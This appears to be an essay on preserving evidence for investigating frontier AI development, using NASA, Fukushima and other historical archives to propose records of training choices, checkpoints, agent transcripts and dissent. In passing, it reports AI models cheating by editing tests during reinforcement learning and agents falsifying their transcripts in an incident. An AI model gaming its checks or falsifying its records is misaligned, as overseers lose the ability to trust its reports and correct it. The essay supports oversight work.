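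Vaughan could see this only because NASA had kept the paperwork for flights on which nothing went wrong. If the archive had started with the argument over launching in cold weather, the story of reckless managers would have been hard to challenge. Similarly, suppose staff at a frontier developer accept a small rate of cheating in one model and a slightly higher rate in each of the next five releases. An investigator who had only the file for the sixth release would see one bad decision and miss the five earlier ones that made it seem normal.

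No one recorded the most important conversation, the argument on 27 January about whether to launch. It took place by telephone conference, with 34 people taking part from Utah, Alabama and Florida. The charts that Thiokol faxed to NASA survive, as does a final page recommending the launch, signed by Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president. The page lists technical reasons, including that the temperature data were inconclusive, but does not name the engineers who had opposed launching. The commission learned who they were from testimony.

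Vaughan's account makes the design of the reviews as important to the inquiry as the behaviour of the managers that night. It does not clear the managers, because documents that people prepare for a formal review tend to make them look as though they are following procedure, and people can follow a procedure negligently.

### Emails and meetings during Columbia's last flight

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch, sixteen days earlier. About 15 minutes after the last signal from the shuttle, the flight director ordered the doors of mission control locked and told the controllers to preserve their notes and data, so the inquiry began with the evidence largely intact.

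The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 formal interviews in just under seven months. Its 2003 report reconstructs, almost day by day, how engineers tried and failed three times to get pictures of the damaged wing from military satellites or telescopes. On 21 January the engineer Rodney Rocha asked in an email whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for help from outside agencies. The next day Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked colleagues whether anybody had a formal requirement for the pictures. Nobody she asked did, and she ended the request without consulting the engineers who were studying the foam strike.

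Rocha then wrote a much stronger email, calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. An archive of only sent messages would not have contained it, and would have made Rocha seem to give in fairly easily.

NASA had recorded the management team's meetings, and the transcripts show how little time the team spent on the foam strike. On 21 January Ham said the foam was not really a factor during the flight because there was not much anyone could do about it. Three days later the team heard a short summary of the engineers' analysis and treated the damage as something to repair after landing. The summary included the engineers' conclusion but little of the uncertainty behind it. The board could compare what the engineers wrote to each other with what their managers heard because both records survived.

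This comparison helped the board conclude that NASA's culture had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had. Vaughan, who worked with the board, helped it trace the parallels with Challenger. Columbia is probably the closest case in this group for AI developers, whose staff also work through email, chat and short meetings. The central question in the Hugging Face incident was similar too: how much of what the on-call staff saw on 27 June had reached their leaders by 5 July.

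### Scattered files on radiation experiments

In January 1994, President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments after newspapers reported that government doctors had injected patients with plutonium in the 1940s. The committee had to search several agencies' files, going back as far as 1944, for experiments that nobody had ever listed in one place.

Agencies first had to decide what to look for. The Department of Defense told its units to include records when in doubt, and many of the records they found were about ordinary medical uses of radiation. Other surviving papers did not show whether a doctor had been treating a patient or running an experiment. Someone searching an AI developer's files for "safety incidents" could have similar trouble if staff had logged them as bugs or failed tests.

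The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments collected hundreds of thousands of pages over a year and a half and published a 925-page report, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP 1995). Its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* sets out the findings and recommendations. The committee also published a supplementary volume on where federal agencies kept their records, so that others could repeat the search.

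Some of the most revealing papers were about secrecy. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that documents on human experiments should stay secret if they "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". The Department of Energy's *Roadmap to the Project* cites this memo and another from the following month, in which officials discussed how widely to apply the rule. The declassification staff were applying it to routine checks on workers and accidental exposures, but a Colonel Cooney wanted it to cover only experiments in which someone had deliberately put radioactive material into a person. Without these memos, later readers might have assumed the secrecy was an ordinary military precaution.

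The committee could not recover records that agencies had destroyed. The Central Intelligence Agency told it that MKULTRA, a secret programme of research on controlling human behaviour, had used every method named in its founding plan except radiation. According to the committee's 1994 interim report, held by the National Security Archive, the agency also said that most of the programme's records had been deliberately destroyed in 1973. The committee therefore had few independent ways to check the claim about radiation.

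The committee's work did leave a better archive. The Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, the government's response to the committee, reports that more than a million pages were transferred to the National Archives and 300,000 searchable pages were put online. It also announces an independent review of how the CIA kept records. A president had ordered all this, and the agencies answered to him. No one has comparable authority over the files of several competing AI companies, some of which may have closed or merged by the time investigators ask for their records.

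### Fukushima without minutes

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The government managed the crisis through a Nuclear Emergency Response Headquarters under the prime minister, Naoto Kan. It made some of the most important decisions of the accident, including evacuation orders, but its staff kept no minutes.

The public learned of this in January 2012. A government review that month found that ten of the fifteen bodies handling the disaster had failed to keep full minutes. In March officials published summaries of the headquarters' meetings, pieced together from participants' notes and recollections. According to the summary of the first meeting, held on the evening of the earthquake, someone warned that the reactors could melt down if cooling did not return before the batteries ran out, in about eight hours.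 This is valuable evidence that the government knew of the danger early. But it is a poor basis for judging who argued for what, because officials assembled it a year later, when everyone knew that the reactors had melted down and that the government's handling of the crisis was in dispute.

Tokyo Electric Power Company, the private operator of the plant, had better evidence of its own discussions because it had recorded videoconferences between the plant and its head office. In August 2012 it began showing journalists about 150 hours of the recordings, much of it without sound.

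Masao Yoshida, the plant manager, also gave a government investigation committee about 28 hours of interviews in 2011. The government had not released the transcripts when he died in 2013. In May 2014 the Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper that had obtained a copy, reported that about 650 workers had left the plant on 15 March 2011 against Yoshida's orders. The government published the transcripts that September. They showed that Yoshida had meant the workers to wait somewhere safe near the plant, that his instruction had been garbled as it was passed on, and that he later thought they had been right to go to a neighbouring plant. The newspaper withdrew its story the same day.

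For more than three months, the public had only one newspaper's reading of a document that almost nobody else could check. The full transcript corrected that reading, but the transcript is still one man's memory of a chaotic week. Investigators could have used minutes taken during the crisis to check his memory against what ministers in Tokyo believed.

### The missing Apollo 11 tapes

When Neil Armstrong stepped onto the moon on 20 July 1969, three tracking stations recorded the original television signal on magnetic data tapes. The picture was much sharper than the one the public saw, which had lost quality when it was converted for broadcast. A group of retired engineers and enthusiasts spent years looking for the tapes. NASA's *The Apollo 11 Telemetry Data Recordings*, the final report on the search, concludes that someone had almost certainly erased and reused them.

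The stations had made the recordings as a backup and sent them to NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Staff there checked the tapes, decided that the Apollo programme no longer needed them, and moved them to a government records centre. About 45 tapes held the moonwalk. They were part of a deposit of 2,614 tape containers. Goddard withdrew nearly all of these containers, mostly in the 1970s.

The searchers never learned who had made the decision. Forms at Goddard described whole shipments as "magnetic tapes", without naming the mission or the kind of data. Its ledgers had large gaps because some departments had dealt with the records centre directly. The withdrawal cards often gave "NASA Goddard" instead of a person's name. One former manager remembered keeping detailed logbooks of every tape but did not know what had become of them, and his predecessor had died in 1997. A senior official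 recalled telling staff to strip the labels from tapes and erase them for reuse, always with approval from the Johnson Space Center in Houston, but nobody could remember who gave that approval.

The explanation that the tapes were reused is therefore an inference. Goddard withdrew 42,996 boxes of tape between 1981 and 1983, and its weekly reports from 1981 describe a severe shortage of tape, partly because Landsat, an Earth-observation programme, needed so much. Richard Nafzger, who led the search, linked the withdrawal to the shortage. Space.com's *NASA Erased First Moonwalk Tapes, But Restores Copies* gives the same probable explanation, but quotes Nafzger as dating a similar withdrawal, of about 40,000 boxes, to between 1970 and 1974.

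NASA found that its staff had followed all the procedures for storing the tapes. The programme that owned the data had no further use for it, and new tape was scarce. Nobody expected that digital technology would later make the original signal worth having. Frontier developers have similar reasons to delete old checkpoints and agent transcripts, which are expensive to store and usually of no further use to the team that made them. They could at least keep a short, permanent log of what they delete, when, under which rule and who approved it. Such a log would cost almost nothing, and a similar one at NASA would have answered most of the searchers' questions.

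Other organisations had the best surviving pictures. The team found good broadcast copies in the archives of the television network CBS and a copy of a tape from NASA's video centre in Sydney. In Australia, a technician had filmed one of the original monitors with a home-movie camera. Some leads failed, including a tape that a retired engineer had kept in his garage for 36 years. He believed it held the moonwalk, but it contained a simulation from 1967. To play it, the team had to persuade Goddard not to close the laboratory with the last suitable machine. An old checkpoint could likewise become unusable if the software needed to run it disappeared.

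### Fogbank and the limits of technical records

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some US nuclear warheads. Production stopped after the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make it again to refurbish the W76 warhead. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make Fogbank because it had kept few records of the process and almost all the experts had retired or left.

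The first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late, and problems with Fogbank cost $69 million. About $22 million of that went to solving the production problems, $23 million to developing a substitute, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay. Poor records were only part of the cause. GAO also blamed a new factory that opened about a year late and the agency's early confidence that it could make the material because it had done so before.

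NNSA denied having forgotten how to make Fogbank. In its answers, which appear in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributed the difficulty to rebuilding a closed factory without the experienced staff. In response to a question that quoted GAO's finding about the records, it disputed the loss of knowledge but did not mention the records.

Los Alamos National Laboratory published its own account in 2009, which The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises. Staff had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records and produced a purer material than the original. But the warhead needed one of the original impurities, so they had to change the process to put it back. Nothing in the surviving records showed that the impurity mattered. This suggests that even good instructions would have been incomplete,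 since people record the steps they think are important. Samples of the original material and a working production line can preserve details that nobody thought to write down. For an AI model, the equivalents would be checkpoints, the exact training data and the code that processed it.

Other parts of the weapons programme kept many more records. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made plutonium parts from 1952 to 1989 and documented its work throughout. Coggeshall's *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (2020) reports that hundreds of boxes of the plant's laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and drawings survive in a federal vault in Denver. Los Alamos employs archivists and historians as well as librarians, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2024). National Security Science's *The Information Issue* (2021) reports that Los Alamos scientists reanalysed the first atomic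 test more than 75 years later, using historical documents that were new to them.

The Fogbank case is more about lost skill than personal responsibility, so it is a weaker guide to accountability than the shuttle cases. It is still relevant to AI investigations because Anthropic corrected its first explanation of its own incidents only by rerunning the model.

### Government files and company files

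Several organisations in these cases were private companies, including Thiokol, a contractor, and Tokyo Electric, which owned the Fukushima plant. But Thiokol had a government customer that demanded formal reviews and received copies of the results, and the Rogers Commission could collect documents from both. Most internal decisions at a frontier developer involve no such customer, so an evaluation report can pass between teams without leaving the company's servers.

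Public duties did not guarantee good records either. The CIA destroyed its files on purpose, NASA lost its tapes while following procedure, and Japan's cabinet ministers met for months without minutes. A company with sound habits could keep better records than any of them. The main difference between public bodies and companies is that a president or parliament can afterwards order an agency to search its files and other agencies to check the result. When METR and Redwood investigated OpenAI, the company chose the period the investigation covered and kept the right to redact.

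Governments also tend to outlast their agencies. When the Atomic Energy Commission closed in 1975, its records passed to successor bodies that the public could still question. If a frontier AI developer failed, its files might go to a buyer with no interest in the company's history, or no one might take them over.

The shuttle programme's routine paperwork would be the hardest for AI developers to copy of the habits that made some of these archives useful. Vaughan could trace the O-ring decisions because NASA stopped before each flight and made people write down why the remaining risk was acceptable. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks, based on a discussion in a chat thread, does not produce a comparable series of records. Preserving evidence quickly is easier for a software company than it was for NASA, since copying a chat workspace or suspending deletion takes minutes.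 Someone needs the authority to order it, as the flight director had on the morning Columbia was lost. Appointing an official historian is easier still, but the historian would depend on both of the other habits. Hadden and Hewlett could have written little if nobody had created and kept the files they used.

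## Which records of training choices should be kept?

Training software automatically records settings and progress figures, which engineers need to restart a run after a failure, but it rarely records the reasons for a choice. For example, Marin, a Stanford project that trains AI models in public, built one with 32 billion parameters. At step 18,500 of the run, the number of text samples the model processed at once fell from 8,192 to 7,680, and about 2,500 steps later it went back up. The run also had sudden jumps in the model's error, so an investigator with only the settings might guess that the team was trying to steady it. The *Marin 32B Retrospective* explains that the team had dropped from four groups of chips to three, and 7,680 divides evenly by three.

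### Records for each stage of development

Risk management standards usually cover recording and reporting, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) leaves them out to keep the review manageable. The list below is a proposal that pairs a record of what staff did at each stage with a record of why they did it.

| Stage | What staff did | Why they did it |
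|---|---|---|
| Data | List of sources, filter code, counts of what each filter removed | Notes on disputed sources and filters, small tests that compared alternatives |
| Code and settings | Exact code version, the settings the run actually used, the hardware | The request behind each change and the reviewer's comments |
| The run | Measurements at each step, restarts, abandoned branches | The on-call engineers' diary |
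| Rewards and training environments | Grading code, tasks, tools, network permissions, samples of high- and low-scoring outputs | Reports of cheating, the options for fixing it, and who chose between them |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies, each with its place in the run | The reason for releasing one and not another |
| Evaluations | Every result, published or not, with prompts, test version and full outputs | The pass mark, the date when staff set it, and the reason for dropping any test |
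| Changes after release | Dated versions of the model, its hidden instructions, filters and tools | The complaint, incident or business request behind each change |

Evidence of what staff left out of the training data is worth keeping. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, kept some of this evidence for its open model *Olmo 3* (2025). It released both the text used in training and the larger pools from which the team drew it, including 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining. Readers can compare the two to see what the team didn't use, but not what it had already removed when cleaning the pools. A frontier developer that filters out virology papers should keep the filter, the number of papers it removed and a well-guarded sample of them. Datasets that developers deleted have already become an issue in copyright lawsuits.

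Some training data comes from other models, which write examples or grade them. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced the models and datasets behind Olmo 3 Instruct and found 409, in chains up to eight links long. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers could trace only documented sources. For about 30% of the links they found across all the models they studied, their only evidence was a technical report or similar document. If one of those 409 sources turns out to be faulty, an investigator will need to know which models inherited the fault.

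A reader who has the code can still be wrong about what staff ran. The experiment behind *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study that used records of AI work sessions as evidence, had 21 runs for each condition, but the saved program also allowed 12 or 33 and defaulted to 12.

Checkpoints are useful because later researchers can test them for things that nobody measured during training. *How2Everything* (2026) used a new test to measure how well saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 write step-by-step instructions. The smallest model scored 0.06 early in pretraining and 1.59 at the end of it. Its score then rose to 6.39 in mid-training, a much shorter stage, and fell to 5.96 after post-training. An investigator could use the same method to find the stage at which a model learned to cheat, and therefore which team's decisions to examine. Closely spaced checkpoints give a more exact answer.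 *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 steps of one small OLMo 2 model, one for every thousand steps.

The labels on saved model checkpoints have to be right. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared OLMo 2 files by their hashes, which are short codes that change if a file changes. The main version of the smallest model did not match the checkpoint that the documentation indicated was final, and the main version of a larger model matched two checkpoints labeled as different stages of training. These are probably filing mistakes, and outsiders caught them because the files were public. If a closed company mislabeled its checkpoints, an investigator could study the wrong model without finding out.

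### What published training logs contain

Meta published an early example of such records in 2022 for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of all the team's development notes, including the full day-to-day logbook, to help other researchers build on the work. According to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*, the 114-page logbook documents the work of the on-call engineers. Some basic facts about the run are still uncertain. Training began on 5 November 2021 and ended on 6 January 2022. Lockwood counts this as 63 days, but Susan Zhang of the OPT team put it at 56. Sources also differ on whether the run used 992 chips or 1,024. Lockwood estimates that the system was actually training for 52% to 59% of the time. The engineers' job was to keep the run going, so their notes are probably more useful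 on breakdowns than on why Meta built the model.

Marin publishes more, and closer to when the work happens. It records each experiment as a GitHub issue, a public discussion page attached to the code. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that Marin also logs the settings, code versions, datasets, measurements and output files for every step of an experiment.

Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model openly describes what went wrong. Training went roughly as expected for about 70,000 steps, apart from jumps in error. Outsiders disagreed about how serious the jumps were, and some told the team it was doomed. The team added three safeguards in turn, but accidentally switched one off for several thousand steps shortly before the run became unmanageable at step 80,000. After two rescue attempts failed, the team added a stabilising component called QK-Norm, and the jumps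 stopped. The team had considered QK-Norm at the start but left it out because two earlier models had trained well without it, a decision it now attributes to "some hubris".

The next problem was contaminated data. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored about 22 points below its weakest rival. The team found that questions from the test were in the training data. Someone had already changed the software to leave them out, but the training run was still using a copy of the data made before the change. The model had learned the questions in one format and did worse when tested on them in another. The team went back to step 160,000 and repeated the last phase with cleaner data and better shuffling, which raised the score from 54.7 to 69.1. An investigator who had only the corrected software would have concluded that the contamination could not have happened.

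According to Marin, the final model trained on about 6.4 trillion tokens. That total excludes the abandoned last phase, which used more than a trillion tokens. A developer that keeps only the history of the finished model will lose the record of branches like this one and the reasons for abandoning them.

Marin has since begun to record what it expects as well as what happens. Before a larger run in spring 2026, it published a prediction that the model's final loss, a measure of error, would be 2.252. Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the result was better than predicted. Frontier developers could do the same for safety tests by writing down the expected result and the pass mark before a run starts. Staff could still move the pass mark afterwards, but the record would show the change.

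Even Marin's account has gaps. Marin thanks six advisers by name, "as well as many people privately", so some of the advice that shaped the run is not on record. The retrospective attributes most decisions to "we", so a reader cannot tell who wanted to carry on through the early warnings or whether anyone on the team objected. The linked discussion pages may show more, but such pages can change, which is why *Everything but the Software* relied on separate snapshots. The retrospective also contains nothing about rewarding good behaviour or deciding whether a model is safe to release, because the 32-billion-parameter model had not been post-trained when Marin wrote about it.

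Logging tools are part of why reasons are missing from the records. Shankar (1999) observed that scientists and systems designers, rather than archivists, usually created electronic laboratory notebooks, and often designed them to capture data efficiently. Training software also captures data efficiently.

### How archivists choose what to keep

Archivists have been making this kind of selection in laboratories and computer companies for decades. In 1985, Joan Haas, Helen Samuels and Barbara Simmons of MIT published *Appraising the Records of Modern Science and Technology*. The guide divides scientific work into activities and discusses the records that each is likely to produce. The Charles Babbage Institute's *Tools for Documenting High-Tech Industry* (1988) summarises their principle as understanding the activity, considering all the documentation available, and preserving the records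 that best document it. *Reappraising Appraising the Records of Modern Science and Technology* (Anderson, Ilieva and Steele, 2022), a progress report, found that most of the 1985 guide's analysis holds up, although the guide predates GitHub and open science.

Brien Brothman of the National Archives of Canada was an early critic of the guide. Replying to Samuels, Krizack and Simmons in *Letters to the Editor*, he complained that it gave too much prominence to "the heroic individual" and too little to the files of funding bodies, journals and government science agencies. An AI archive could easily make the same mistake, because the company that rents out the chips, the firms that sell data and the contractors who build the training environments hold some of the evidence about a training run.

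Bruce Bruemmer and Sheldon Hochheiser adapted the method for business in *The High-Technology Company* (1989), after the computer maker Control Data Corporation gave them access to its files. They described seven business functions: basic research, research and development, planning, marketing, production, sales, and product support and enhancement. To avoid reading everything, they used "documentary probes." The archivist picks one product or project, learns its history, follows it through the functions, interviews the people who worked on it, and then looks for the records.

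The two researchers scanned more than 12,000 pages of box lists for their three probes, retrieved nearly 500 boxes, and with their colleagues held over thirty interviews. The records in storage tended to reflect the perspective of senior executives, while middle managers gave more useful accounts of how the work was done. The files on the company's first computer contained little about how it was sold. Hedstrom (1990), in *Reviews*, thought the approach would suit large organisations with too many records to survey, because archivists can work out from a company's functions where important records should be and use interviews to fill the gaps. Bruemmer and Kaplan (2001), in *Realizing the Concept*, recall that within a year the company's changing fortunes would have made the project impossible.

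Suppose a frontier developer spends twelve days training a coding model by reinforcement learning. On day five, a monitor shows that the model is passing some tasks by editing the tests. One engineer wants to go back to the checkpoint from day three, before the cheating began. The team lead wants to fix the grading code and continue training, because the sales team has promised a customer the model by the end of the month, and the team does this.

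Dalhousie Libraries' *Archival appraisal of research data* suggests that data from experiments is generally less valuable than observations of the world, because scientists can often repeat an experiment. It makes exceptions for experiments that were controversial, time-consuming, or difficult or expensive to reproduce. The invented training run meets all of these criteria. Developers could delete the logs of a two-hour trial of new data-loading software after a few months, because such a trial would probably meet none of them.

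A documentary probe would then show where the evidence is. The research team has the grading code from before and after the fix, and the engineers who run the training system have the checkpoints and the on-call diary. The promise to the customer is in the sales team's email, where nobody looking through training logs would find it. The support team may later receive complaints that the model edits tests. The developer should permanently keep both versions of the grading code, the on-call diary, the promise to the customer, any such complaints, the engineer's exchange with the team lead, the checkpoints from days three, five and twelve, and a random sample of the outputs that earned high scores. It could delete most of the other checkpoints and the chips' temperature readings once the model has been in use for a year without a related incident.

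Developers should keep transcripts of agents' visits to real websites for longer than they keep most test logs. Staff can repeat a test in a sealed environment, at least approximately, but they can't repeat a visit to a real website because the site will have changed.

### The cost of keeping checkpoints

A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so a hundred checkpoints take up 200 terabytes. The sums below use assumed prices of $1 per terabyte per month for archive storage, where files take hours to retrieve, and $20 for storage that staff can read immediately.

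These 2 terabytes are the model's weights, or parameters, which are enough to run the model. To resume training from a checkpoint, engineers also need the optimiser state, a running history of the adjustments to each parameter. Marin's team had to rebuild part of this history in one of its rescue attempts. In a common setup, the weights and optimiser state together take about 14 bytes per parameter.

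| What the developer keeps from 100 checkpoints | Size | Yearly cost at $1 | Yearly cost at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, one copy | 200 TB | $2,400 | $48,000 |
| Weights, three copies | 600 TB | $7,200 | $144,000 |
| Weights and optimiser state, three copies | 4,200 TB | $50,400 | $1,008,000 |

Staff cost far more than archive storage. If an archivist and a security engineer together cost $500,000 a year (also an assumption), they cost about 200 times as much as keeping one copy of the weights. Only the largest set on fast storage costs more than these two employees, and few people need to retrieve a five-year-old checkpoint within seconds. Staff would still cost far more if archive prices were several times higher.

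The security risk of keeping checkpoints is harder to estimate. A thief with a frontier model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and a checkpoint from before safety training may be more dangerous than the finished model. Developers also have to guard each extra copy for as long as it exists. Encrypting the copies and keeping them offline reduces the risk but makes them slower to use. The risk is a good reason to keep a few well-chosen checkpoints from each run instead of all of them.

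*Model Weight Preservation is not enough* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of an AI system's budget on storing it. Bostrom was mainly concerned with the possible interests of the AI systems, but he also mentioned history and later research. On a budget of $100 million, 0.1% would pay to store one archive copy of the weights from all hundred checkpoints for about forty years.

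### What saved weights leave out

For each release, a developer should save a dated copy of the whole system, including the settings that connected its parts. A commercial chatbot or agent consists of the model's weights, hidden instructions, tools such as a web browser, safety filters, and software that turns the model's calculations into text. Someone who loads only the weights twenty years from now will not have the product that people used. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on context, prompts, tools and the other systems they interact with.

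Outsiders cannot assemble the bundle from the public website. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine captures static pages but not functions that depend on a server, according to the Association of Canadian Archivists' presentation, so a saved copy of a chatbot's page is just an empty text box.

Even with the complete bundle, the model may not give the same answers. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) warns that using the same random seed does not guarantee the same text on the type of hardware it used. The researchers therefore released their stored outputs so that others could recalculate the results without running a model. But they had cut each output off at 300 characters, and about seven in ten outputs from the wordier models reached that limit. Developers should keep the full outputs of important safety tests.

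Retraining the model from the original data is even less reliable. Chips round off their calculations, and when thousands work together, the order in which they combine results can vary. The resulting differences are tiny at first but can grow over hundreds of thousands of steps. Google's article *Stanford's Marin foundation model* calls complete reproducibility "a formidable engineering problem" because engineers have to control every source of variation. To repeat Marin's 32-billion-parameter run exactly, they would have to change chips at the same steps and switch off the same safeguard, which was originally switched off by mistake. An approximate copy may be enough to test whether a certain dataset encourages cheating, but it can't establish what the original model would have done on a particular day.

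### Retired models

Anthropic has made the clearest public promise to preserve old models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic calls this a low-cost step. Keeping old models available to customers is more expensive, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models.

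Anthropic also promised to interview models when it retires them, and to preserve the transcripts with a report on how each model was used. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were mostly neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

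Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users, and to developers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it has not committed to doing the same for every model. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the original commitments went beyond anything at other AI labs, but the field still needed a practical way to give people access to older models.

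These commitments would be of limited help to an investigator. They do not mention checkpoints from the middle of training, so the preserved weights might show that a model cheats but not when it started. The commitments also last only as long as the company exists. The interviews are weak evidence about development, because a model was not present when staff decided how to train it. Anthropic also cautions that the answers can depend on the context and on the model's trust in the company.

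Vale argues on the forum LessWrong that the history of AI is already disappearing, because many models run only on their developers' servers and become inaccessible when the developers retire them. Researchers can then no longer check old findings about a model or compare it with its successors. "Disappearing" may be too strong a word when a company still has the weights, as Anthropic says it does. But outsiders usually cannot confirm that a company has kept them, and an investigator who is refused access is not much better off than if the weights had been deleted.

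*Model Weight Preservation is not enough* calls on companies to keep as many of a model's conversations as possible, in case each instance of a model matters morally, and notes that text takes up little space. Users' privacy is a strong objection, and few of those conversations have anything to do with how the model was built. The case is much stronger for keeping conversations in which the developer's own staff use the model to build the next one.

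### Transcripts of AI systems doing research

Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain. When an AI agent chooses a data filter or rewrites a grading rule, its transcript may be the only record of the alternatives it considered. Human engineers seldom write down the options they rejected, so investigators could know more about an agent's choices than a person's.

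Developers also need logs that agents cannot edit, showing the commands the agents ran and the files they changed, because transcripts may be inaccurate. A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, and agents in the July incident falsified some of their transcripts.

*Everything but the Software* gives a modest example of how to organise this material. Its evidence index identifies the AI session, the turn in the conversation and the version of the instructions. The archive keeps written sources apart from the participants' recollections and lists missing links. A developer could attach similar references to every change in its training code, so that an investigator could trace a line of code to the session that produced it.

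The cost of storage is not a serious obstacle to keeping transcripts. Anthropic's search for incidents covered roughly 481 million transcripts. If they averaged one megabyte each, which is a guess, they would take up about 481 terabytes and cost less than $6,000 a year to store at the archive price above. A better reason to delete transcripts is that they can contain passwords, personal data and trade secrets.

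How long developers keep a session should depend on what the agent changed. They should permanently keep the full transcript of any session that was connected to an incident, or that affected the training data, rewards, evaluations or safeguards of a model they later released or used widely inside the company. They could keep other development sessions until a year after they retire the last model that the work contributed to, then reduce each one to a short entry that identifies the agent, its instructions, who assigned the task, what changed, and who approved the change.

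Developers should also keep full records of a random sample of development sessions, perhaps 1% of the total, for the same reason that Vaughan needed the paperwork from uneventful shuttle flights. Searching for suspicious sessions is a poor substitute because a search can miss most of the relevant activity, as OpenAI's first search did after the July incident.

Records of human approvals should be more detailed than they usually are. Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes in a day and its supervisor approves them all in ten minutes. The transcripts may contain a reason for every change, but the supervisor cannot have read many of those reasons. An approval log should show which changes the supervisor opened and when, so that an investigator can tell whether the supervisor considered a change or approved it without looking.

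## How should safety deliberations and dissent be recorded?

An approval log can show that a supervisor opened a change before approving it, but not whether a colleague thought the change was a bad idea or how the supervisor answered. Recording those requires a decision record, and Rosenbacke and colleagues have proposed one for frontier developers.

Their record answers five questions:

- Who supplied the evidence?
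- Who challenged the decision beforehand, and what did they say?
- Who decided?
- Could the decision still be stopped and undone?
- What happened afterwards?

The decision-maker has to be a named person, not a committee or a job title, and senior enough to be held accountable for the decision. The person who challenges the decision must not have pay or promotion that depends on it going through. The record also has to show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge.

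An independent supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would get a summary. Only the supervisor would see the names of people who raised challenges, so that a junior engineer could object without being punished for it later, but the summary would name anyone who overrode a warning. There is some reason to protect challengers. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI defended firing safety researchers over an alleged breach of trust, while the researchers said that others would now be afraid to raise concerns. Three of the four people behind the proposal work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in seeing companies adopt it.

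The first four answers have to be in writing before anyone acts on the decision. The engineer's warning in the chat thread about the release date could still have changed the plan on the day it was sent. If someone fills in the form a week after the launch, the same warning looks like part of a careful process, even if the head of research never read it. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that such a record shows only that dissent was heard, not that it could have changed anything. The fifth answer has to come later, so staff should add it as a dated entry and leave the first four unchanged. In an emergency, an on-call engineer could write two lines at the time and a fuller entry the next day, marked as late.

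A record has no consequences by itself, so the proposal would require a public review that names the decision-maker after serious harm or a credible sign that the process failed. Reviewers would ask whether staff disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic. They would not judge the decision by its outcome, because people who expect to be judged that way avoid difficult cases, as a surgeon might refuse the sickest patients to keep the death rate down. Under this rule, a manager who wrote down a sensible reason for overriding a warning would be safer than one who wrote nothing.

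### Two forms already in use

Software engineers have a short form for recording design choices, the architecture decision record. The programmer Michael Nygard described it in a 2011 blog post, *Documenting Architecture Decisions*. He worried that new team members who didn't know the reason for an old choice could only accept it or change it blindly. Each record is one or two pages long and has a title, a status (such as proposed or accepted), the context that forced a choice, the decision, and the consequences, including the bad ones. The team numbers the records and keeps them with the code. When it reverses a decision, it marks the old record as superseded and writes a new one, so the earlier reasoning stays on record.

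Nygard's form would suit AI training well, because engineers already work with the tools and can write a page in less than an hour. But it has no space for naming an objector or a decision-maker, and the team writes the decision as a sentence beginning "We will". Some later templates add the options considered and the names of the people who decided. A developer would still need to add a line for the challenge and one for the reply.

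Makers of medical devices in the United States have to keep a much larger file. From the 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration required a design history file for each type of device, with records showing that the company had followed its approved design plan. Each formal design review had to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review, and the file had to list the date and the reviewers' names.

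On 2 February 2026, the Quality Management System Regulation replaced most of those provisions with an international standard, ISO 13485, which calls the file a design and development file. Companies must include in it, or refer to, records showing that the design met the requirements and records of later changes. Records of each review must still list the participants and the date, but the standard does not expressly repeat the requirement for a reviewer from outside the design stage under review. Companies must keep the records for the lifetime of the device, and for at least two years after its release.

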